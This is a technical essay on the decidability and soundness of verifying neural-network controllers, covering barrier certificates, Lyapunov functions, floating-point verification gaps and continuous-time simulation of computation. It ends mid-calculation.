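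They explain the idea with a system of four states connected by arrows. A certificate assigns a number to each state so that the numbers never increase along an arrow and the unsafe state has a higher number than the initial one. By the duality theorem of linear programming, either such numbers exist or one unit of flow can travel along the arrows from the initial state to the unsafe one, tracing a dangerous path. The proof for differential equations replaces the arrows with a continuous flow.

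The condition about a decreasing function is restrictive, because on a bounded domain such a function has a limited range R and decreases at a rate of at least some m, so no trajectory can stay in the domain for longer than R/m. The theorem therefore suits a vehicle that passes through a region, but not a controller meant to hold a plant near a set point indefinitely. However, the theorem fails without the condition. The system x' = x − 1 with the single starting state 1 and the unsafe state 2 is safe and satisfies all the other assumptions, but the argument above shows that it has no certificate. To get round this restriction when all trajectories converge to one equilibrium, Prajna and Rantzer suggest leaving a neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the domain.

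The theorem usually doesn't cover ReLU controllers either, because their closed loops are not continuously differentiable. They can still have certificates, as x² − 0.81 shows. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some differentiable certificate exists. Under its assumptions, one can adjust that certificate slightly and approximate it by a polynomial, but the theorem puts no limit on the degree, so an engineer who has tried every degree up to 10 without success still doesn't know whether degree 12 would work.

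Research on stability gives a clear example of how a fixed form of certificate can fail. An equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and every trajectory converges to it. The usual proof is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every other trajectory. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo showed in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011) that a simple polynomial system in the plane can be stable without having a polynomial certificate. One system with this property is

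x' = −x + xy,  y' = −y.

The function ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that it is stable. But some trajectories make an enormous detour first. From the point (10, 10) the state travels to about (8,103, 1) before it returns to zero, and in general a start at (k, k) leads to (eᵏ⁻¹, 1). A Lyapunov function would have to be lower at the second point than at the first. As k grows, a polynomial increases only polynomially at the starting points but exponentially at the later ones, so it cannot satisfy this. (If the polynomial happens not to depend on x along the line y = 1, the same argument works on a nearby line.)

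Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, give a planar system of degree seven that has no analytic Lyapunov function, even close to the equilibrium. A function is analytic if a power series describes it near every point. All networks of sigmoid or tanh units are analytic, so no such network, however large, can be an exact Lyapunov function for this system.

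Neither example is a serious obstacle to certifying safety on a bounded region. The difficulty arises far from the equilibrium in the 2011 example and right at the equilibrium in the 2018 example, and an engineer can usually exclude both places from the region. For some systems, a simple form is always sufficient. Ahmadi and El Khadir's *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) shows this for polynomial systems in which scaling the state multiplies all the rates by a fixed power of the scale. If such a system is asymptotically stable, it has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of two polynomials, and semidefinite programming can find it.

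### Relative completeness

Differential dynamic logic is more flexible than any fixed form of certificate. In 2012 Platzer proved that the logic is complete relative to differential equations. This means that if one could use every true statement about differential equations alone as an axiom, every true statement about a hybrid system would have a proof. He showed that the same holds with discrete programs in place of differential equations. Combining continuous motion with discrete decisions therefore adds no difficulty beyond that of either one alone.

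This does not give an algorithm, because no computer can list all the true statements about differential equations. Even simple equations can express claims about whole numbers. The system s' = c, c' = −s, starting from s = 0 and c = 1, has the solution s = sin t, which is zero exactly when t is a multiple of π. A formula can use these times to pick out the whole numbers and then express any claim about their sums and products. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can list all the true claims of this kind. The completeness theorems for robust systems do not need such a list of axioms, but they cover fewer statements.

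The axioms a certifier is missing are often facts about which regions are invariant. In the aircraft study, Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and the region from an earlier proof by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and co-authors, and the automated part of the work began only after that.

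## The view that the digital implementation is what must be verified

Most proofs for particular controllers treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. The chip in an insulin pump computes a slightly different function, because it stores each number in, say, 8, 32 or 64 bits. A statement that is true of the ideal network may therefore be false of the program on the chip. However, a chip has only finitely many states, so the undecidability theorems don't apply to the chip on its own.

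### Finitely many states

Suppose that n bits hold everything in the controller that can change between rounds, which excludes the fixed weights. Suppose also that each variable in the plant model takes values on a grid within a bounded range, so that m bits describe the plant's state. The closed loop then has at most N = 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ states. If each state determines the next, any run of more than N states contains a repeat, after which the loop cycles forever. Running it for N rounds from each starting state therefore settles whether it ever reaches the unsafe set. If disturbances allow several next states, a computer can find every reachable state by marking the starting states, then their successors, and so on until there are no new states to mark.

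This procedure decides safety for unlimited time and needs no margin of robustness. It also works for the networks that simulate computers, because finite precision removes most of their memory. At two bits per cell, a 64-bit fixed-point number holds only 32 cells of the tape in Bournez and colleagues' network, and a 64-bit floating-point number holds about 26. Once the tape is full, writing another symbol at the front pushes out the symbol at the far end. Schilling and Zimmermann's two-counter network loses even more. In Minsky's translation from Turing machines to counters, a tape that spells the number t in binary becomes a counter value of at least 2ᵗ, so a 64-bit counter can represent only tapes with t up to 63, which is six cells.

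Marking every state is practical only for small systems. A controller with 16 bits of memory and a plant model with two 12-bit variables have 2⁴⁰ joint states, about 1.1 trillion, and storing a one-bit mark for each takes 137 gigabytes. Two more 12-bit variables raise the total to 2⁶⁴ states, and the marks then take 2.3 million terabytes.

### How hard the finite problem is

The midpoint recursion that Blanc and Bournez use for robust systems also works here. It uses far less memory in exchange for more time, and it puts reachability over unlimited time in PSPACE, provided that one round can be computed in polynomial time. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, rely on a 1983 result of this kind by Hana Galperin and Avi Wigderson about huge graphs with short descriptions. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because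 a network whose state consists of n separate bits can carry out one step of any program with n bits of memory. Finite precision therefore turns an undecidable problem into a PSPACE-complete one, the same class that Blanc found for robust systems on the real numbers.

Verifying a single pass can be PSPACE-hard too. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved this for quantised networks, which calculate with few-bit numbers to save time and energy. Their theorem applies to a particular setting:

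- The network uses k-bit fixed-point numbers, and its units cut values off above as well as below.
- Any input is allowed.
- The condition on the output is a bit-vector formula, which can test numbers for equality and apply AND, OR and NOT to all their bits at once.
- The problem description gives the number of bits in binary, so a few digits can specify an enormous width.

The proof turns Boolean formulas with "for every" and "there is" into networks. One example is the statement "for every a there is a b with a ≠ b", where a and b are 0 or 1. The network uses 2-bit numbers, with one bit for each value of a. One output is always 01 and lists the values of a. The other output copies a free input and lists the choice of b for each value of a. The output condition requires the two numbers to differ in both bits. The input 10 achieves this, so the statement is true. In the false statement "there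 is a b such that for every a, a ≠ b", the choice of b cannot depend on a, so the network allows only 00 and 11, and neither differs from 01 in both bits. With 40 "for every" variables, the numbers are 2⁴⁰ bits wide, although that width can be written in only 41 binary digits.

No controller calculates with trillion-bit numbers, and at ordinary widths this extra hardness disappears. If the network's weights are already in the finite format, Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete. The certificate is an input, and the checker runs the network on it. They arrive at this overall picture for a single pass:

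| Arithmetic | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | not considered |
| Finite format, weights already converted | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed point, width in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating point, width in binary, exponent size constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating point, all widths in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

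The gap in the last row comes from addition. An algorithm that adds fixed-point numbers bit by bit only has to store a carry. When floating-point numbers have very different exponents, it must first shift one of them, which may require storing exponentially many bits.

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the quantised network, since bit-vector formulas alone are only NP-complete, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the formulas, since quantised networks with linear conditions are only NP-complete. Both facts are correct, which suggests that the hardness requires a quantised network combined with bit-vector formulas, together with an exponentially large width.

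Quantised networks are still harder for existing tools. A ReLU unit on real numbers has two straight pieces, which suits linear programming. With k-bit numbers the same unit becomes a staircase with up to 2ᵏ flat steps. Henzinger and colleagues instead translated the network into a logical formula and simplified it before passing it to a solver. They tested a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, and checked whether changing each pixel by at most ε could change its classification. For ε = 1 they solved all 99 cases, against 92 for the best earlier method. For ε = 4 they solved 54 of 97, against one.

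### The plant stays continuous

The finite-state argument depends on a finite plant model, but a real plant is not finite. A digital controller attached to a physical plant is a hybrid automaton whose modes are the controller's states, and reachability for hybrid automata is undecidable in general. A small construction shows that this matters even for a controller with only a few bits of memory and a crude sensor, because the plant can supply the missing memory.

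Let x be a plant variable between 0 and 1 with

x' = (ln 4)(ax + b),

where the controller chooses a and b once per second and holds them. If a = 1, the value one second later is 4x + 3b. If a = −1, it is (x + 3b)/4. If both are zero, x stays where it is.

Let x encode a tape as before, with the base-4 digits 1 and 3 for the symbols 0 and 1. A one-bit sensor that reports whether x is above 5/8 is enough to read the first digit d. To remove this digit, the controller sets a = 1 and b = −d/3, which gives 4x − d. To write a digit d at the front, it sets a = −1 and b = d/3, which gives (x + d)/4.

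The tape 0, 1, 1 is encoded as x = 31/64. This is below 5/8, so the controller reads the digit 1 and sets b = −1/3. A second later, x is 15/16. This is above 5/8, so the controller reads the digit 3 and sets b = −1, and x moves to 3/4.

With two such variables, one for the tape on each side of the head, the controller can run any Turing machine while storing little more than the machine's internal state. A blank tape of zeros is encoded as x = 1/3. If the controller also pushes a third variable into the unsafe set when the machine halts, no algorithm can decide safety for all such loops, because it would solve the halting problem. This is true even though the controller is a finite-state program with a short list of commands and the two tape variables stay between 0 and 1. Verifying the digital implementation bit for bit would not make safety decidable for these loops.

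No physical plant has this much memory. Each time the controller removes a digit, any error in x grows fourfold, so a plant with disturbances of about 10⁻⁶ has roughly ten usable cells. But this limit comes from noise and does not depend on the number of bits in the controller.

### Assumptions that restore decidability

One way to make the plant finite is to replace it with a finite abstraction, such as a grid like the one for robust systems, and draw an arrow from one cell to another wherever some trajectory could make that move in one round. Combining this abstraction with the controller's states gives a finite graph that a computer can search. However, a path to danger in the graph may not match any real trajectory, because the trajectory behind one arrow may end at a different point in the cell from where the next arrow's trajectory begins.

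The search therefore decides safety for the real plant only if the abstraction is exact. In the early 1990s Rajeev Alur and David Dill found an exact finite abstraction for automata whose only real-valued variables are clocks. The plant in the construction above has no exact finite abstraction, because two values of x that agree in their first hundred digits can still lead to different behaviour later.

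Bounded noise also restores decidability if the system is robustly safe and stays in a bounded region, as the robustness theorems require. For a digital controller, the noise model should include small sensor errors as well as disturbances to the plant, because the command jumps whenever the state crosses one of the sensor's rounding thresholds.

Finite precision does not automatically provide this noise. When a sensor rounds x to one bit, the controller does not receive the remaining digits, but they are still in the plant, and the controller can read them later.

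### Why a proof about real numbers can fail for the program

Even if the plant behaves as modeled, the program might compute a different function from the one in the proof. In the running example, the command is −clip(2x), where clip(z) = ReLU(z+1) − ReLU(z−1) − 1, and its magnitude never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic. Suppose the controller uses 32-bit floating point, the usual default for neural networks, which keeps 24 significant binary digits.

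Take x = 1 − 2⁻²⁴, the largest number below 1 in this format. Then z = 2 − 2⁻²³, which the format stores exactly. The exact value of z + 1 is 3 − 2⁻²³, but between 2 and 4 the format contains only multiples of 2⁻²², so the computer rounds the sum to 3. It computes z − 1 = 1 − 2⁻²³ exactly. The result depends on which subtraction comes next.

| Order of the two subtractions | Calculation | Result |
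|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z−1), then 1 | 3 − (1 − 2⁻²³) rounds to 2, and 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 1, then ReLU(z−1) | 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − (1 − 2⁻²³) = 1 + 2⁻²³ | about 1.00000012 |

When the terms are added in the second order, the command exceeds a limit, although a correct proof guarantees that the real-valued network's command stays within it. The two programs have the same weights, input and number format. Their outputs differ because floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Programmers rarely choose the order themselves, because compilers and mathematical libraries rearrange sums for speed. On parallel hardware, the order can even change between runs.

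The error is tiny here, but large intermediate values can make it as large as the answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result is 0 if the expression is evaluated from left to right and 1 if the two large numbers cancel first.

Rounding can also break properties that a proof assumes. The function x/(|x| + 1), called SoftSign, is a substitute for a sigmoid that takes less computation, and in exact arithmetic it always increases with x. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version does not. At x = 15 it gives 0.9375, but at about 15.0000029 it gives about 0.9374999. The gap between representable numbers doubles at 16, and the denominator for the larger input falls between two of them.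 The computer rounds it up, which more than cancels the increase in the numerator. A proof that a controller always brakes harder as an obstacle gets closer could fail in this way.

### Existing verifiers and deployed programs

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the program that runs. To test verifiers for practical soundness, they altered a small digit-recognition network so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of its additions. One altered version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another switched between the same two accuracies on one graphics processor when the batch size changed from 1 to 10 images.

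The experimenters then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on 100 images. Because the altered networks can misclassify almost everything in some environment, a practically sound verifier should certify none of the images. All ten passed this test on the easiest network, and all ten failed it on at least two others. One network on which all ten failed showed no fault in the eight environments tested, so in that case the verifiers missed a possible order of operations rather than an observed fault.

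Someone sabotaged these networks, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often an ordinary network would cause trouble. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives better evidence. Murray examined a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and whose code has been formally proved correct. It certifies that no change of size ε or less in an image can alter the network's answer, assuming the network also runs in exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary 32-bit networks, but only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the values researchers normally use, such as 0.3, he found none among the certified test images.

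When he let an adversary choose some of the network's parameters, false certificates appeared at the normal values too. He found 24 among 9,549 certified images of handwritten digits, and 370, or 7.9 per cent, among certified small colour photographs. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. So rounding seems to be a minor danger for honestly trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic but a serious one for networks from an untrusted supplier, and verification that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the two.

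Practical soundness is easier to achieve if the computing environment is predictable. According to Szász and colleagues, interval arithmetic is sound for the deployed program if it follows the program's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. Otherwise the verifier has to cover every possible order, and they suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard. An embedded controller that runs one compiled program on one processor core can probably meet this condition more easily than a data centre can. Fixed-point arithmetic also helps, because adding whole numbers is exact, so the order doesn't matter unless the sum overflows.

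But the certified program must also be the one that runs. Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026) point out in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* that engineers usually verify a network on a workstation and then move it to an embedded device with different arithmetic. On such devices, radiation or a deliberate attack can also flip stored bits. A finite-state proof covers these flips only if its model includes them as possible transitions.

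### Verifying the code itself

The most direct response is to verify the program instead of the network. General-purpose software verifiers already analyze C code, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs, 450 safe and 462 unsafe. The programs ranged from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and 296 came from reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers.

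On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent, and reached no verdict on the rest. More than one in five of their verdicts was therefore wrong, and a wrong verdict is worse than none. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time. Part of the difficulty is that the C standard leaves the exact results of functions such as the exponential to each library, but the tools did little better when Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions.

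The finite-state argument works for the smallest programs. Manino and colleagues checked 115 properties of elementary functions, such as being symmetric or never decreasing, by trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit inputs, and found that 29 were false in floating point. For a network with two 32-bit inputs, the same method would need 1.8 × 10¹⁹ runs.

### Bounding the difference instead

It is usually easier to keep the proof about real numbers and add a bound on how far the program's output can differ from the exact result. Murray does this for classifiers, using the winning class's lead over a rival in the program's output. In exact arithmetic, changing the input by ε can reduce this lead by at most Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the lead. The program has no useful Lipschitz constant, because two almost identical inputs can fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold and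 produce outputs a fixed distance apart.

His argument therefore passes through the exact network. It goes from the program to the exact network at the original input, which costs at most E₁, then to the changed input, which costs at most Lε, and back to the program there, which costs at most E₂. The program's answer cannot change if

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

To find E₁ and E₂, Murray works through the layers in order. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by at most a factor that depends on its weights, and it adds rounding errors proportional to the size of its inputs. Running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference gives tighter values. The table shows the share of test cases he could certify for four networks in 32-bit arithmetic.

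| Test data | Assuming exact arithmetic | With worst-case rounding bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing images (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on photographs is large because their input values are much larger relative to ε, which makes the rounding errors larger compared with the change that the certificate has to cover. The size of the network has little to do with it, since a character-recognition network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points.

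The method lost no certifications in 64-bit arithmetic but could certify nothing in 16-bit. With 3,072 inputs and a relative error of up to 2⁻¹¹ per operation, the accumulated error bound in 16-bit arithmetic is larger than the sum. A computer has checked the mathematical theory but not the Python program that applies it, so even here the code may not match the proof.

Murray's experiments involve single passes through classifiers, but the idea suits controllers well, because an error in the command acts on the plant like a disturbance. A proof of robust safety therefore covers any program whose commands stay close enough to the ideal ones. In the running example, x' = x + u, an error in u adds directly to x'. With initial set A (|x| ≤ 0.8), the loop tolerates disturbances up to 0.2, and the rounding error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ found above is more than a million times smaller. Reading the state only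 at intervals adds further errors, which are often much larger. With initial set B (|x| ≤ 1), there is no margin, so no bound on the rounding error would be small enough, and a proof would have to model the program's arithmetic exactly near x = 1.

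## Whether a neural network acting in truly continuous time can simulate a computer

The undecidability proofs for neural controllers all describe loops that run in discrete steps. Schilling and Zimmermann's network and the width-4 network of Bournez and colleagues compute a whole new state from the old one and then jump to it. Under continuous actuation, the state changes gradually and the network responds to every intermediate state. If that made reachability decidable, the view that no general procedure can exist would not apply to continuous controllers. Mathematicians have shown that many kinds of differential equation can simulate a computer, but no published theorem quite establishes this for ReLU networks.

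### Fields with constant velocities

For the fixed-velocity fields of Asarin, Maler and Pnueli, reachability is decidable in the plane but not in three dimensions. Crossing a region takes a position s on one border to a position a·s + b on another. In the plane, trajectories cannot cross, so a trajectory that keeps returning to the same border must meet it further and further along in one direction. It therefore settles into a fixed cycle of borders, and one formula describes every later lap. If that formula is s/2 + 1/4, for example, the crossing points approach 1/2, and an algorithm can work out whether the trajectory meets the target on the way. In three dimensions, trajectories can pass over and under one another, and a position on a border has two coordinates, which can hold the two halves of a Turing machine's tape.

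These fields change abruptly at the borders, so two trajectories can merge, which erases the difference between them. A trajectory can also spiral into a point, crossing infinitely many borders in a finite time, if each lap takes half as long as the one before. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* reports that Asarin and Maler used such spirals to solve, in finite time, problems that no Turing machine can solve. A ReLU closed loop cannot merge two trajectories or reach the centre of a spiral in finite time, because its field is Lipschitz. Two different trajectories in a Lipschitz field never meet, and the centre of a spiral is an equilibrium, which is a trajectory of its own.

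### How a smooth flow computes in steps

To apply a function f to a whole number again and again, a flow has to hold the old value still until it has computed the new one. The usual method keeps the value in two variables that take turns. In the version that *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* presents, the equations are

y₁' = c · (f(r(y₂)) − y₁)³ · θ(sin 2πt)

y₂' = c · (r(y₁) − y₂)³ · θ(−sin 2πt).

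Here θ(s) is e^(−1/s) for positive s and zero otherwise, so it works as a switch. The function r rounds, with r(y) = n whenever y is within 1/4 of the whole number n.

Suppose that f doubles its input and both variables start at 3. During the first half of the time unit, the second switch is off and y₂ stays at 3, while y₁ moves towards f(3) = 6. It comes within 1/4 of 6 without reaching it, so r(y₁) is exactly 6. In the second half, y₁ stays constant and y₂ moves towards 6. At the start of the next time unit, r(y₂) = 6 and y₁ starts moving towards 12.

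The cubic term bounds the final error regardless of the size of the jump. If e is the distance from y₁ to its target, then e' = −cθe³, so 1/e² grows by 2c times the integral of the switch θ, which is about 0.104 over half a time unit. With c = 80, the distance at the end is below 1/4 however large it was at the start. If y₁ moved at a rate proportional to the distance instead, bigger jumps would leave bigger errors.

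This flow is smooth but not analytic, because an analytic function that is constant for a while is constant for ever. Physicists mostly write their laws with analytic functions, and polynomials are analytic too. In 2008 Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu solved the problem by letting the waiting variable drift a little and then correcting the drift. One of their correcting functions is

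σ(x) = x − 0.2 sin(2πx).

The function leaves whole numbers unchanged and moves nearby values towards them. Applying it repeatedly to 3.25 gives 3.05, then 2.988, then 3.003. If a value is within 1/4 of a whole number, each application reduces its distance from that number to at most about 26 per cent of what it was.

### Noise and room

Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu also proved that their simulation tolerates noise. *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations* (Graça and Zhong, 2021) restates the theorem. Even if the starting values are wrong by up to 1/4, and the rates of change are wrong at every moment by up to a fixed amount below 1/2, the state stays close enough to the correct configuration for rounding to recover it, for as long as the machine runs.

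The original version needed six variables for two copies of the three numbers that describe a configuration. Graça and Zhong reduce this to two variables by packing each copy into one number. They pack two whole numbers with the formula I(x, y) = ((x + y)² + 3x + y)/2, which turns (2, 1) into 8. Because the formula contains squares, it magnifies an error roughly in proportion to the size of the numbers, so they first apply a correction that gets stronger as the numbers grow. The two remaining variables appear to be the two that take turns, with time as a separate input. That would explain why the result is consistent with the decidability of constant-velocity fields in the plane, which do not change with time.

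The noise-tolerant simulation stores its tape as a whole number, so it needs an unbounded domain. It therefore does not contradict the theorem that reachability is decidable for robust systems on a bounded domain. In a bounded domain such as the four-dimensional unit cube, only about 10²⁴ points fit at least 10⁻⁶ apart, which gives about 80 bits of memory.

The robust simulation needs a range of values that soon exceeds anything physical. With two symbols and a blank, 100 cells on one side of the head require numbers up to 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If the variable were a position in metres, its range would be far larger than the observable universe, which is about 10²⁷ metres across. So the theorem is a poor guide to what a machine of ordinary size can do when it is disturbed.

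### Polynomial plants

Adding variables lets us replace sines, cosines and arctangents with polynomials. For example, if s = sin u and k = cos u, then s' = u'k and k' = −u's. Polynomial equations can therefore simulate Turing machines too. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2021) turns a time-varying polynomial simulation into one whose equations do not depend explicitly on time. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reports that polynomial equations have the same computational power as Turing machines, and that rational coefficients are enough for the simulation.

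Reachability under continuous actuation is undecidable for closed loops with nonlinear plants. One example uses a polynomial equation that simulates a universal machine as the plant and a network that always outputs zero as the controller. Because the network contributes nothing, the result only shows that a complicated enough plant is hard to verify by itself.

For polynomial plants, not even a time limit helps unless the state is also bounded. If x' = f(x) simulates a machine, consider

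x' = f(x)(1 + w²),  w' = 1 + w²,  w(0) = 0.

The solution has w = tan t, and x passes through the same states as before, but reaches at time t the state it previously reached at time tan t. As t approaches π/2, tan t grows without limit, so an infinite computation fits into less than 1.6 time units. *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (Bournez, Graça and Pouly, 2018) therefore measures a computation's duration by the length of its trajectory, which speeding up does not change. By this measure, equations with trajectories of polynomial length solve exactly the problems that computers solve in polynomial time.

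A linear plant with a ReLU controller cannot speed up in this way. Its closed loop is Lipschitz, so the state grows at most exponentially and never reaches infinity in finite time. For general smooth differential equations, no algorithm can decide whether the state reaches infinity in finite time. Huynh (2024) shows this with a geometric argument in *A simple geometric construction of an ODE with undecidable blow-ups*. He starts from a smooth, reversible map Φ on a four-dimensional torus that carries out one step of a universal machine. Each point p then travels at constant speed along an interval from 0 to 1, whose far end is glued to the start of the interval for Φ(p), so each trip along an interval is one step of the machine. He places the resulting shape inside a ball in ordinary space so that only the halting states touch the surface. He then stretches the ball until its surface lies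 at infinity, so the solution escapes to infinity in finite time exactly when the machine halts.

The stage before the stretching, an exact simulation by a smooth field in a bounded region, matters more for controllers. Such a field is Lipschitz in that region. Cristopher Moore conjectured in 1998 that analytic maps on a bounded space cannot do the same with any reasonable encoding. Graça and Zhong report that the polynomial field of Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas is universal on spheres of 17 or more dimensions, which makes it a counterexample. So a continuous-time system can be smooth, Lipschitz and bounded and still have an undecidable reachability problem. However, the closed loop of a linear plant and a ReLU network is always piecewise affine, and none of these fields is.

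### A theorem about a discretised network

Bournez and colleagues extend their width-4 result to neural ODEs using a five-dimensional vector field. The field is Lipschitz, piecewise affine in the state, and switches to a new formula at the start of each time unit. Its activations are leaky ReLUs, which return αz instead of 0 for negative z, with α between 0 and 1. An ordinary ReLU equals (leaky(z) − αz)/(1 − α), but keeping z available for this calculation requires the fifth dimension.

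The theorem is about the sequence of states that a splitting method computes at step size 1. A splitting method separates the field into parts and applies each part alone for the whole step, one after the other, although in the real system they act together. Here one part computes a layer's weighted sums and the other applies its activation function. This sequence reproduces the network's output exactly, so the earlier complexity results, including undecidability with no time bound, also hold for the sequence.

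Bournez and colleagues acknowledge that the true solution of the differential equation need not follow this sequence. Splitting methods are accurate only for small steps, and a step of size 1 is not small.

Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, shows how much a neural ODE and its discretisation can differ. With step size h, it replaces x by x + hx'. For the equation x' = N(x) − x and h = 1, the next state is x + (N(x) − x) = N(x). Every network that runs in rounds is therefore an Euler discretisation of some neural ODE. For the width-4 network, the vector field N(x) − x has only four dimensions and does not change with time. The Euler version also avoids a difficulty in the splitting proof, which assumes non-singular weight matrices. Leaky ReLU layers with such weights never map two different states to the same one, but a Turing machine does so whenever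 it erases a symbol.

Now let N(x) = 1 − x, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In rounds, a start at 0 gives the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever. The differential equation is x' = 1 − 2x, and its solution from 0 is

x(t) = (1 − e^(−2t))/2,

which rises towards 1/2 and never gets there. If the unsafe set is x ≥ 0.9, the loop in rounds is unsafe and the continuous one is safe. Even the simplest logical operation, turning a bit into its opposite, is lost.

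Bournez and colleagues conclude that verifying a five-dimensional neural ODE involves the full range of computational hardness. This holds for verifying the output of a numerical solver with step size 1, but it does not follow for a controller that acts on a plant continuously.

### Continuous networks with finite memory

Older research on recurrent networks proves less about memory but does concern the true flow. In the model that John Hopfield published in 1984, the state uᵢ of each unit follows an equation that, with constants simplified, reads

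uᵢ' = −uᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ σ(uⱼ) + Iᵢ,

where the weight Wᵢⱼ between two units is the same in both directions and Iᵢ is a constant input. If σ is a straight ramp cut off at both ends, two ReLU units can compute it, so the whole system is a ReLU neural ODE. Hopfield showed that a certain energy decreases along every trajectory until the network comes to rest. A network of this kind cannot even switch one bit on and off for ever.

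Yet *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* reports that Pekka Orponen and Jiří Šíma proved that these networks can simulate any discrete-time network whose units take only the values 0 and 1. The number of units needed grows only in proportion to the size of the simulated network. The simulation is possible because these networks can take exponentially long to come to rest, and part of the network can produce 2ⁿ clock pulses before then. That is enough for a program with n bits of memory, which either halts within 2ⁿ steps or never halts.

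A ReLU network can therefore run programs even in continuous time. Reachability for these systems is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. The result also shows a limit of stability proofs, because every one of these networks has a Lyapunov function, yet the state in which it comes to rest can depend on an exponentially long computation.

It is tempting to obtain unlimited memory from the universal approximation theorem. On a bounded region, a large enough ReLU network can match any continuous function to within any ε > 0, including a field that simulates a universal machine. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the original field, the trajectories of the two fields from the same starting state differ at time t by at most

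ε(e^(Lt) − 1)/L.

For any fixed length of time, a small enough ε keeps the network close to its intended trajectory. Over unlimited time the error bound grows without limit, so the argument works only if the original simulation tolerates some fixed error.

Simulations with unlimited memory and a fixed tolerance need an unbounded region, where the approximation theorem no longer applies. A ReLU network has finitely many affine regions, so along any straight line it is affine from some point on. The correcting function x − 0.2 sin(2πx) oscillates for ever, so no ReLU network stays close to it everywhere. If the robust simulation of Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu is limited to tapes of n cells, it stays in a bounded region, and a large enough network with a periodic clock signal can run the limited machine for ever. Like Orponen and Šíma's theorem, this gives a continuous network any finite amount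 of memory but not an infinite amount.

### The open question

Bournez and colleagues leave two questions open. The first is whether the continuous flow of some time-independent, Lipschitz, piecewise-affine field can simulate a universal machine, so that the trajectory comes close to an accepting region exactly when the machine accepts. The second, stronger question is whether the flow can exactly match a network's successive outputs at integer times. *Primitive Recursion without Composition* (2026) also works in discrete time, giving an exact model of ReLU computation that runs in rounds. No later paper seems to have answered either question.

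If the plant is x' = u, the closed loop is x' = π(x), so every ReLU neural ODE is also the closed loop of a linear plant with a ReLU controller. If these ODEs can simulate a computer, reachability over unlimited time is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers under continuous actuation, just as it is when the controller acts in rounds. A proof that they cannot would not provide a decision procedure. Even with a single affine region, exact reachability includes the unsolved Skolem–Pisot problem. Neither answer would affect the theorem that a search always finishes on robustly safe systems in a bounded region.

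An elementary construction suggests that the answer to the first question is yes. It is not a published theorem and needs independent checking, but each step is a short calculation. It begins with a clock made of two variables:

p' = −q,  q' = ReLU(p − L) − ReLU(−p − L).

The clock starts at p = −L, q = −1, moves to p = L at speed 1, makes a half turn, comes back with q = 1, makes another half turn and starts again. A piecewise-affine function of p and q can serve as a switch g that, on the way out, rises steadily from 0 to 1 in one time unit, stays at 1 for a time T and falls back to 0 in one time unit. The switch stays at 0 on the way back because q has the opposite sign.

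The flow also has to add a number v between 0 and 1, which depends only on variables that are standing still, to another variable z. A ReLU network cannot multiply v by g, but it can compute the smaller of the two. Setting z' = min(v, g) adds

Tv + 2v − v²

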